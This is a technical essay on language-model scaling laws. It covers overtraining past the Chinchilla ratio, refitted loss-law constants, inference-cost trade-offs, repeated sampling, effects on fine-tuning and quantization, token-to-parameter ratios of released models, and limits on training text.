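### Training at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) went further, training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They used web text and code, with a single pass over the data. Only the 150-million-parameter model was trained at more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, reaching 1.5 trillion tokens at the highest ratio.

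The loss kept falling as the number of training tokens grew, though each further drop took far more tokens than the last. The average score on a large set of benchmarks also kept improving. When the researchers plotted loss against compute separately for each ratio of tokens to parameters, the lines for ratios from 20 to 500 were nearly parallel. This confirms the main finding of Gadre and colleagues on different data and a different architecture. Training at ratios below 20 used compute less efficiently.

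The researchers refitted the three-term law several times, each time including longer runs. The first six columns below are theirs, with the original Chinchilla constants for comparison. The last two, calculated by applying the penalty function to each pair of exponents, give the share of compute that a follower keeps if its model is 4 or 12 times smaller than the optimum for that fit.

| Runs in the fit | α | β | A | B | E | Kept, 4 times too small | Kept, 12 times too small |
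|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7.199 | 25.97 | 0.17 | 82% | 54% |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 14.23 | 39.54 | 0.98 | 76% | 42% |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 17.07 | 35.80 | 0.95 | 76% | 42% |
| All runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 33.66 | 138.9 | 1.45 | 68% | 31% |
| Original Chinchilla constants | 0.34 | 0.28 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 1.69 | 55% | 16% |

Scaling laws fitted only to runs with ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overstate the value of extra tokens, and so underestimate how much overtraining raises loss at a given budget. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the fit to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter predicts that going from 100 to 1,000 will lower the loss by 0.25 nats, while the fit to all runs predicts 0.14. If a follower overtrains a model a quarter of the optimal size, the estimated share of its compute that remains effective is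 82% under the first fit and 68% under the second.

In the worked example, however, even the fit to all runs gives a milder penalty than the 2024 constants. With that fit, the tenfold lead looks 15-fold rather than 19-fold when the follower's model is 4 times too small, and 33-fold rather than 69-fold when it is 12 times too small. Smaller exponents make loss rise more slowly as a developer moves away from the optimum.

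These constants are not a good replacement for the 2024 ones, because the fits disagree about where the optimum is. At 10^24 FLOP, the fit to ordinary runs puts it at about 60 tokens per parameter and the fit to all runs puts it at fewer than 2, although ratios below 20 were inefficient in the same experiments. Rounding the exponents to two decimals explains only part of this disagreement. Many combinations of the floor E and the exponents also fit the 47 runs about equally well, because larger exponents can offset a higher floor, and E ranges from 0.17 to 1.45 in the table. None of the fits matched the very long runs of the 150-million-parameter model. Sardana and colleagues conclude that the three-term formula is too rigid to describe both small and large models over such a wide range of ratios.

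### Is there a critical model size?

According to Sardana and colleagues, Harm de Vries hypothesised in a 2023 blog post, *Go smol or go home*, that a model below about 30% of the optimal size can't match the optimal model however many tokens it trains on. They found no evidence for this, since the loss never levelled off, and they conclude that very small models can match larger ones with enough data. They add that behaviour could change beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter.

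The lack of a plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can improve forever and still never reach a given target, because the term A/N^α remains even with unlimited data. The three-term law in fact implies a critical size. At the optimum, the size term makes up β/(α+β) of the reducible loss. A smaller model can match the optimal one only if its size term alone is below the whole of that reducible loss, which requires

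N/N_opt > (β/(α+β))^(1/α).

With the 2024 constants, the limit is 15% of the optimal size. The compute needed to match the optimal model rises steeply as model size approaches this limit, from 2.6 times the optimal model's compute at 30% of the optimal size to 4.5 times at 25% and 14 times at 20%. The 30% in the hypothesis is therefore closer to the point where matching the optimal model takes much more compute than to the point where it becomes impossible.

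An 8-billion-parameter follower model trained with 10^24 FLOP is 8% of the optimal size for that budget, which is below the limit. Its reducible loss can't fall below 0.173 nats, whereas the optimal model reaches 0.143. Under this law, no amount of further training would make it better than a compute-optimal run of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The limit is uncertain because it depends strongly on the exponents. The fit to all 47 runs gives a limit of 4% of the optimal size. A direct test would be to train models of a tenth to a third of the optimal size for as long as possible and check which reach the optimal model's loss.

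### Does extra text help small models less?

Two larger sets of experiments show that how much extra text lowers the loss depends on the model's size. The three-term law doesn't account for this, because its data term, B/D^β, doesn't contain N.

For *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and compared pairs of runs at the same model size, one with √2 times as many tokens as the other. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels everything that depends on size alone, so under the three-term law the difference shouldn't depend on model size, but it did. They proposed a law called Farseer, in which both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term vary with model size. On larger runs outside the fit, including one with 25 billion parameters, its average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for the three-term law.

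A simpler correction came from Meta. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, used 404 of the Farseer runs and 134 of their own. They estimated how the benefit of a larger model changes as the amount of text grows, and found that the two reinforce each other: scaling both lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. Their law adds a single exponent, here called q, around the two terms:

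L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^q.

When q = 1, the formula is the ordinary three-term law. On the general text data, q was between 0.31 and 0.45. An overtrained model pairs a small network with a lot of text, so it misses out on the reinforcement, and the three-term law will tend to underestimate its loss. Sardana and colleagues also found that models on very long runs learn more slowly than the three-term law predicts.

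Videau and colleagues also tested each law by fitting it without the eight highest-compute runs at each of 14 ratios and then predicting those runs. For ratios of 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the average error was 1.94% with the three-term law and 0.42% with their own law. A separate power law for each ratio had an error of 0.86%, which supports the straight lines in the 104-model testbed.

The new law keeps the lines parallel as well. If a model is k times too small, the sum in brackets grows by the factor f(k), and the reducible loss by f(k)^q. The frontier's exponent is also multiplied by q, so q cancels when the loss is converted back into compute. Two developers who overtrain by the same factor therefore still have the compute ratio that their budgets suggest. The size of the penalty for a lone overtrainer does change, because the fitted α and β are different:

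| Fit | Kept, 4 times too small | Tenfold lead looks like | Kept, 12 times too small | Tenfold lead looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 constants | 52% | 19-fold | 14% | 69-fold |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | 68% | 15-fold | 31% | 33-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 53% | 19-fold | 16% | 64-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 30% | 33-fold | 4% | about 250-fold |

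For a model a quarter of the optimal size, the tenfold lead looks like a 15- to 33-fold lead, and the 19-fold estimate is a reasonable middle value. For the 8-billion-parameter follower, the estimates differ by more than a factor of seven, so the figure of 69 is only a rough guide. The fit to Meta's runs also gives a critical model size of 35% of the optimum, close to De Vries's 30%.

On the original Chinchilla runs, where q is about 0.77, Meta's new law predicts loss about as well as the old one. Videau and colleagues think the reinforcement is stronger in some datasets than in others partly because researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size differently. Because its strength varies, an analyst can't apply the same correction to every developer.

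### Fitting a law that covers overtrained models

Some of the disagreement between these fits comes from the choice of training runs. If every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters and α is close to β, the size and data terms fall at nearly the same rate as models grow. The losses then determine only their sum, not how much each contributes. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that such a fit becomes unstable as the exponents approach each other. Many different sets of constants fit the data almost equally well but give different predictions at other ratios.

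The five-run fit behind the 0.7% prediction is close to this case. Four of its runs have 20 tokens per parameter, so only the fifth, an overtrained run of an 11-million-parameter model, separates a from b. This may be another reason the fit misplaces the optimum. Kricheli and colleagues consider the full 104-model testbed varied enough, and expect the 47 runs with ratios up to 10,000 to be as well.

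They also trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters. Fits to a grid of model sizes and data amounts predicted new runs better than fits to a narrow range of fixed ratios of data to model size in 97% of comparisons. This advantage mostly disappeared on larger models released by other groups, where grid fits were better in only about half of the comparisons at equal numbers of runs. The mathematical point holds at any scale, but how much it matters in practice for large models is still unclear. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) gives it some separate support. The paper found that laws fitted only to compute-optimal runs were less accurate for overtrained models, and it concludes that the fit has to include overtrained runs.

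Overtraining is measured relative to the optimal number of tokens per parameter, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. Li and colleagues conclude that this optimum rises steadily with compute. Videau and colleagues estimated it directly from the slopes of the loss, using runs from the same project, and found that it falls with compute. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the optimum for these runs is about 380 tokens per parameter under the three-term law and 20 to 40 under Videau and colleagues' analysis. On Meta's own runs the fitted optimum rises with compute, so the direction seems to depend on the data and the training recipe.

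A leading developer that trains at 380 tokens per parameter with that budget could therefore be exactly on the compute-optimal frontier, or its model could be three to four times too small. In the second case, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with only a half to two thirds of the compute.

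## Why do developers overtrain anyway, and how far do they go?

Developers overtrain mainly to get a model that takes less compute to serve, and they accept using more compute in training to get it. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to process each token for a user, so a model half the size needs about half the compute per token.

### The lifetime-cost objective

Sardana and colleagues turned this trade-off into an optimisation problem. Let D_inf be the number of tokens the model will read and write for users over its lifetime. The developer picks a target loss ℓ and then chooses N and D to

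minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ.

The frontier comes from the reverse problem, which fixes the compute and minimises the loss. No closed formula gives the best N and D once D_inf is above zero, so the researchers solved for them numerically. The condition that holds at the optimum is simple, however:

α·A/N^α = (1 + D_inf/(3D))·β·B/D^β.

With no users, the bracket equals 1 and the condition is the same as for the frontier. With users, the bracket is larger, so the best model has more of its remaining loss in the size term and less in the data term, which means it is smaller and trains on more tokens. The 3 is there because a training token takes three times as much compute as a served one.

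In the paper's main example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total. In a second example, the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. It saves 28% by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. The table reconstructs both cases from the original Chinchilla constants before rounding:

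| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (10^22 FLOP) | Serving compute (10^22 FLOP) | Total (10^22 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, compute-optimal | 0.62 trillion | 4.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| 7 billion, same loss | 1.33 trillion | 5.6 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| 30 billion, compute-optimal | 1.68 trillion | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 13.6 billion, same loss | 4.76 trillion | 39 | 27 | 66 |

The reconstructed savings are 16% and 27%, each about a percentage point below the published figures. In the first case, the developer uses 16% more training compute to halve its serving bill. Its frontier-equivalent compute is 86% of its actual training compute in the first case and 78% in the second.

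### How much serving justifies how much overtraining

The same condition gives a general rule with the 2024 constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. The first column below compares the tokens served with the tokens a compute-optimal model of the same loss would train on. The next three columns compare the model that uses the least compute over its lifetime with the compute-optimal one.

| Tokens served | Model size | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Training compute still counting | Lifetime compute saved |
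|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to training tokens | 0.75 times | 1.8 times | 1.03 times | 97% | 4% |
| 10 times | 0.44 times | 7.3 times | 1.4 times | 71% | 34% |
| 100 times | 0.28 times | 43 times | 3.2 times | 31% | 64% |

A model with few users should stay close to the frontier. When it is optimal to train on ten times as many tokens, the developer spends about as much compute on serving the model as on training it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* similarly argues that AI companies should spend comparable amounts of compute on the two, provided they can trade one for the other without losing performance.

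The essay starts from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. If a leading developer serves that many tokens and wants to match the loss of a compute-optimal 10^25 FLOP run, its best model is about half the compute-optimal size, is trained on about 95 tokens per parameter and takes 29% more training compute.

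The best degree of overtraining depends on the number of users, so a leader and a follower may have good reason to choose differently. For example, a leader might serve 100 times as many tokens as its optimal model would be trained on, and a follower only as many as its own would be. If both minimise their costs correctly, a tenfold lead in training compute looks like a 3.2-fold lead when judged by loss.

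The calculation assumes, among other things, that the developer can forecast demand before training, and demand depends on how long the model stays in use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. That December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. If such gains lead a developer to replace its models every few months, it serves fewer tokens with each one, which weakens the case for extreme overtraining.

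Sardana and colleagues also assume that two models with equal loss attract equal demand, though they note that the smaller one may attract more because it answers faster. Models on very long runs learn more slowly than the loss law predicts, so the estimated savings in the last row of the table are probably too high.

### Repeated sampling as a second reason

Sardana and colleagues count one answer per request. Many systems now generate several answers to the same question and choose among them, which gives small models another advantage because they can make more attempts with the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents Train-to-Test, a scaling law for this case.

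If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The researchers define a loss as the average of −ln(pass@k) over a benchmark's questions. Earlier work had found that repeated sampling lowers such a loss roughly as a power law in k, so they added a fourth term to the three-term law. With H and h as the new constants, it reads

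L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + H/k^h.

They then set two budgets. Training has to satisfy 6ND ≤ C_train, as before, and inference has to satisfy 2Nk ≤ C_inf, where one pass through the model takes 2N FLOP. A developer that uses its whole inference budget can make k = C_inf/(2N) attempts. With C_inf at 140 billion FLOP, a 70-billion-parameter model gets one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten.

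Substituting this k makes the new term H·(2N/C_inf)^h, which grows with model size. The best split of a fixed training budget then satisfies

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β + h·H/k^h.

Like the bracket in the lifetime-cost condition, the extra term on the right moves the optimum towards a smaller model and more training tokens.

A second version of the law predicts pass@k directly. It models the spread of p across questions with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on N and D. Putting only the average p into the formula would overstate pass@k, because questions differ in difficulty. For example, if a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, its average p is 10%, and the formula gives a pass@10 of 65%. The true figure is 45%, because extra attempts don't help on the questions it can't solve.

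### The 106-checkpoint test

Roberts and colleagues started with 85 models from Porian and colleagues' experiments and trained another 21 on more tokens per parameter. The 106 models range from 5 million to 901 million parameters, were trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens, and cover 12 levels of training compute up to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. They tested every model on eight tasks, four from public benchmarks and four that they generated with other language models.

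Both versions of the law recommend far more overtraining than the 20-to-1 rule, and the version that predicts accuracy recommends the most. To test the two versions, the researchers fitted them to the 85 original models alone and predicted how the new overtrained models would perform. The average error was 2.8% for the loss version and 8.4% for the accuracy version, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

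They also compared the best overtrained model with the best conventionally trained one at the highest training budget, giving each an inference budget of 2 × 10^9 FLOP. The overtrained model scored higher on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, the overtrained model had 37 million parameters and scored 49.9%, while the conventionally trained one had 455 million and scored 27.3%. At that training budget, the smaller model has about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and the larger one about 21. The inference budget allows 27 attempts with the smaller model and two with the larger one.

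Some of the other wins are less informative. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%, so both models failed almost completely. On five tasks, the conventional model was the largest in the suite, with 901 million parameters. It was trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter, and its compute budget allowed only one attempt.

The advantage remained after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The researchers fine-tuned the models on three of the public benchmarks, either on questions and answers or on the answers alone. On SciQ, another science test, the best overtrained model scored 56.1% against 29.0% after training on questions and answers, and 66.8% against 57.6% after training on answers alone. The recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat but stayed far above the conventional ratio.

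### What the sampling law leaves out

The experiments cover models with fewer than a billion parameters on simple tasks with one correct answer. Applying the law at 10^25 FLOP means extrapolating from training budgets about 400,000 times smaller.

Another problem is that pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, while a user needs one answer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) points out that the law leaves out the work of finding the correct attempt. This takes little work where a program can check each answer, as in many coding problems and formal proofs. The small model loses some of its advantage if the system needs a second model to judge the attempts, or picks the wrong one. The budget 2Nk also assumes that all models write answers of the same length.

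The law holds the exponent h constant, so it assumes that training doesn't change how much extra attempts help. In the simplified linear model in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), however, more training data can make each additional attempt more useful until the effect levels off. Under those conditions, the best policy puts more compute into training than a fixed exponent suggests. Fine-tuning could have the opposite effect. In a discussion recorded in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), a questioner noted that heavily tuned models may give more uniform answers and so gain less from repeated attempts. Roberts replied that the law doesn't model how much compute goes into fine-tuning.

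### Exchanging training compute for inference

Data from released models give a rough idea of how far inference can replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by estimated training compute and compares how many tokens the best models in each group used on a benchmark. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000.

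Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) more inference for one order of magnitude less training, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. The difference in inference compute is probably even smaller, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters. If both groups had models of the optimal size, the group with less training compute would need about 3.3 times less compute per token, so its total inference compute would be only 4 to 5 times higher.

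The exchange has limits: scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number. The exchange also varies by task. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger took about 9 times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about 5 times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service. These figures rely on estimates of training compute for most closed models, and the models differ in much besides compute.

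A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute can therefore match some of the leader's benchmark scores by generating longer answers. Longer answers don't change its next-token loss, which is one reason benchmark gaps and loss gaps can differ.

### Harder to fine-tune

Overtraining can have drawbacks that don't appear in the loss of the original, or "base", model. Developers almost always change a model after its main training run, and these changes may degrade a heavily trained model more than a less heavily trained one.

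In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its training. The base model kept improving until its training ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about as good as the 1.5-trillion-token version. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-7B showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

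The saved versions of OLMo-1B came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as training length. To separate the two, the researchers trained their own models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, which worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer. Beyond some training length, this growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement in the base model.

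The loss around a trained model's parameters can be pictured as a valley. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by a small step Δ, the original loss rises by approximately

½·‖Δ‖²·κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the step and κ is the curvature of the valley in that direction. A model in a steep valley therefore forgets more than one in a flat valley after a step of the same length.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that developers can control much of this. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) traced the steepness to lowering the learning rate near the end of training. They fine-tuned four open one-billion-parameter models and found that low learning rates preserved more of the models' original abilities, even when the models learned the new task equally well.

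Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the main training run instead. They used an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss surface, which roughly doubles the compute per step. To limit the extra compute, they applied it only to a final phase of 50 billion tokens, on an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model forgot 31% less than one trained the usual way.

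This makes it hard to justify a fixed fine-tuning penalty for overtraining. The decline in OLMo-1B happened under ordinary settings, but it began at a ratio few large models reach, and better settings reduce it.

### Harder to compress

The speed at which a model generates text is often limited by how quickly the hardware can read its parameters from memory. Developers therefore quantize models, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run but usually raises its loss.

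Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and quantized each one to several levels of precision. The models had 30 million to 220 million parameters and trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. Because the fitted exponents for N and D were similar, the increase in loss from quantizing an ordinary 16-bit model to P bits is approximately

δ ≈ c·(D/N)^g·e^(−P/s),

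where c, g and s are positive constants. The damage grows with the number of tokens per parameter and grows exponentially as bits are removed. At a high enough ratio, further training raises δ by more than it lowers the original loss, and the compressed model gets worse.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar trend in saved versions of the open Pythia models. The damage grew as D^0.53, so training on ten times as many tokens made it about 3.4 times larger.

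Here too, later evidence suggests that the learning rate causes much of the damage. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the damage at hundreds of points in the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply once the rate came down.

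They also trained a 160-million-parameter model for different lengths, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. Quantization did similar damage at every length. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' analysis, damage grew with data under the original schedule but grew more slowly, or not at all, under the alternative schedule. The 2024 law therefore accurately describes one way of training, but a model from a long run doesn't have to compress badly. Averaging several versions of the parameters also reduced the damage, and Watts and colleagues' flat-valley phase cut the loss from 4-bit quantization by 40%.

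### How far released models go

Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* collects the parameter and token counts that developers publish. Most of the larger models in the table below come from there. The table adds smaller models using figures from Springer and colleagues (Llama 3 8B), Roberts and colleagues (the Gemma models), Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (SmolLM3) and Snorkel AI (LFM2.5). For an ordinary dense model, active and total parameters are the same.

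| Model | Developer | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Google | 2024 | 7 billion | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 | 857 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
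| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 2024 | 9 billion | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 | 889 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 2024 | 73 billion | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 248 | 248 |
| Hunyuan-Large | Tencent | 2024 | 389 billion | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 135 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
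| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 2025 | 3 billion | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,667 | 3,667 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15.5 |
| LFM2.5-350M | Liquid AI | 2026 | 0.35 billion | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 80,000 |

An appendix to Roberts and colleagues' paper mislabels the two Gemma models' tokens-per-parameter ratios, 857 and 889, as multiples of the recommended ratio. The correct multiples, using the 20-to-1 rule, are about 43 and 44.

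Every model in the table trained on more than 20 tokens per active parameter, whereas the Chinese model GLM-130B trained on 3 tokens per parameter in 2022. Whether the mixture-of-experts models look overtrained depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Even by active parameters, their optimal ratio is higher than that of dense models, so DeepSeek-V3, at 400 tokens per active parameter, is less overtrained than a dense model with the same ratio would be.

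The degree of overtraining differs widely among Meta's three Llama models. The estimates below use the 2024 constants. The last column gives the number of served tokens at which each model's split between size and data would minimise lifetime compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Size compared with optimum | Compute still counting | Served tokens that would justify the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
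| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 10 times too small | 18% | 190 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 times too small | 58% | 65 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too small | 94% | 16 trillion |

The largest model used 53 times the training compute of the smallest but has about 270 times its frontier-equivalent compute. An analyst who put both on one curve would underestimate the second ratio by a factor of about five, even though the models come from the same company. The figure for the 8-billion-parameter model is rough because the penalty is uncertain for models this far below the optimum.

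At OpenAI's rate of 100 billion tokens a day, serving 190 trillion tokens would take about five years. A free model that thousands of companies run on their own hardware might reach that total. But developers also make small models because large ones don't fit on a laptop or a phone. For those models, the device determines N, rather than the lifetime-cost objective, and the developer trains for as long as the loss improves enough to justify the cost.

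Overtraining has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights rose 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and that models from around mid-2025 had about 20 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the optimum shrinks to 0.58 times its previous value each year. A model k times too small has k² times the optimal ratio, so this implies that the ratio roughly triples each year. The two estimates agree, although they draw on overlapping data. Part of the increase comes from the spread of mixture-of-experts designs.

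### Closed models and chip-poor developers

We can't tell from this how far the leading closed models are from the frontier, because their developers rarely publish parameter or token counts. Developers don't always disclose token counts even for open-weight models. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists the training tokens of xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed, and Epoch AI's figure of 6.2 trillion is a speculative estimate.

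Reinforcement learning is a reason to expect heavy overtraining in closed models. The model practises on problems and learns from its successes, which requires it to generate huge amounts of text. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens this way, at about 20% of the cost of training its base model. A smaller model needs less compute to generate that text, so a developer can gain from overtraining before it has any users. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning may have pushed models to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. That is an outsider's estimate, and no leading company has confirmed it.

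It is also unclear whether developers with few chips overtrain more than those with many. The gap in resources can be large. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A shortage of chips for serving users makes a small model more attractive. But a company with more users can save more on serving costs, so the leader also has a strong reason to overtrain.

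The published ratios don't settle the question. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B are almost the same size and were trained on 214 and 248 tokens per parameter, although Meta had far more chips than Alibaba. Among mixture-of-experts models, DBRX from the American company Databricks has 333 tokens per active parameter, between Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-V3. The largest dense models, Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, have the lowest ratios, with Nemotron at 26. Yet Meta also trained Llama 3 8B at 1,875. Most large models of 2024 and 2025 were trained on 7 to 18 trillion tokens whatever their size, so a high ratio mainly means that the model is small.

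The degree of overtraining affects any comparison of budgets based on loss. Suppose a closed leader and a follower both train dense models, and the leader uses ten times as much compute. If the leader trains at 100 times the optimal ratio and the follower at 20 times, the difference in loss implies only about a fourfold compute lead under the 2024 constants. If the ratios are swapped, it implies a 26-fold lead.

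## What happens to the curve when fresh text runs out?

The amount of fresh text needed to stay on the frontier grows roughly with the square root of compute. With the 2024 constants, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as large as any in Epoch AI's records, needs about 36 trillion tokens. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the amount of text needed will grow about 2.2-fold a year. Overtrained models need even more text for the same compute.

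### How much usable text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised their 2022 estimates of the supply of public text written by humans. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) by the average amount of plain text on a page (about 7,000 bytes), then divided by the number of bytes in a token (about 4). After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion tokens.

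Much of this text is too low-quality to train on. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from earlier filtering experiments that developers can use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens. They then multiplied this by up to five, because models can train on the same text more than once. This gives an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

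The 300 trillion figure therefore already includes the benefit of repetition, so applying a repetition formula to it would count that benefit twice. A compute-optimal run would use the whole effective stock at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected training runs to reach that level in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for full use of the stock. If developers overtrain fivefold, the expected date is a year earlier, in 2027.

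Distinct text runs short earlier. With the 2024 constants, a compute-optimal run needs 100 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run on record. Below that compute, a developer who trains near the optimal ratio and accepts ordinary filtered web text doesn't have to repeat all of it. Text runs short sooner for a developer who wants only the best text, or text in one language or field.

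### Repeated text as discounted fresh text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model gains from repeated text. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on subsets of a web corpus, for up to 900 billion tokens and up to 1,500 epochs. An epoch is one pass over the available text, so a model trained for R epochs on U unique tokens sees D = UR tokens in total.

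Their law keeps the three terms of the ordinary loss law but replaces D with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = U·[1 + R\*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R\*))].

R − 1 is the number of repeats after the first pass. The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, and the constant R\* sets how slowly the value fades. With the fitted R\* of about 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth 10.5. The effective amount of text never exceeds 16 times the unique text, however long training runs.

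In the best-known comparison, one model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion fresh tokens, and another of the same size made four passes over 44 billion. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher. Smaller models also showed no significant drop in performance on 19 language tasks with up to about four passes over the same data.

The 0.5% rise in loss is a much larger share of the reducible loss, because most of the total is the floor E. With the 2024 constants, a model of this size and training length has a loss of about 2.15 nats, so the rise is about 0.011 nats, or 3% of the reducible loss. A compute-optimal run on fresh text could match the loss of the run on repeated text with about a sixth less compute. The discount formula predicts less than half of this rise. One pair of runs can't show which figure is closer, but training for four epochs does raise the loss slightly.

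The formula also can't predict that an extra epoch will raise the loss, because D_eff only grows. Yet in some experiments, including runs of 44 epochs, the loss began rising partway through training and ended far above the prediction. Muennighoff and colleagues left this out of the law because they expected regularisation, which limits how much a model memorises its training text, to prevent it.

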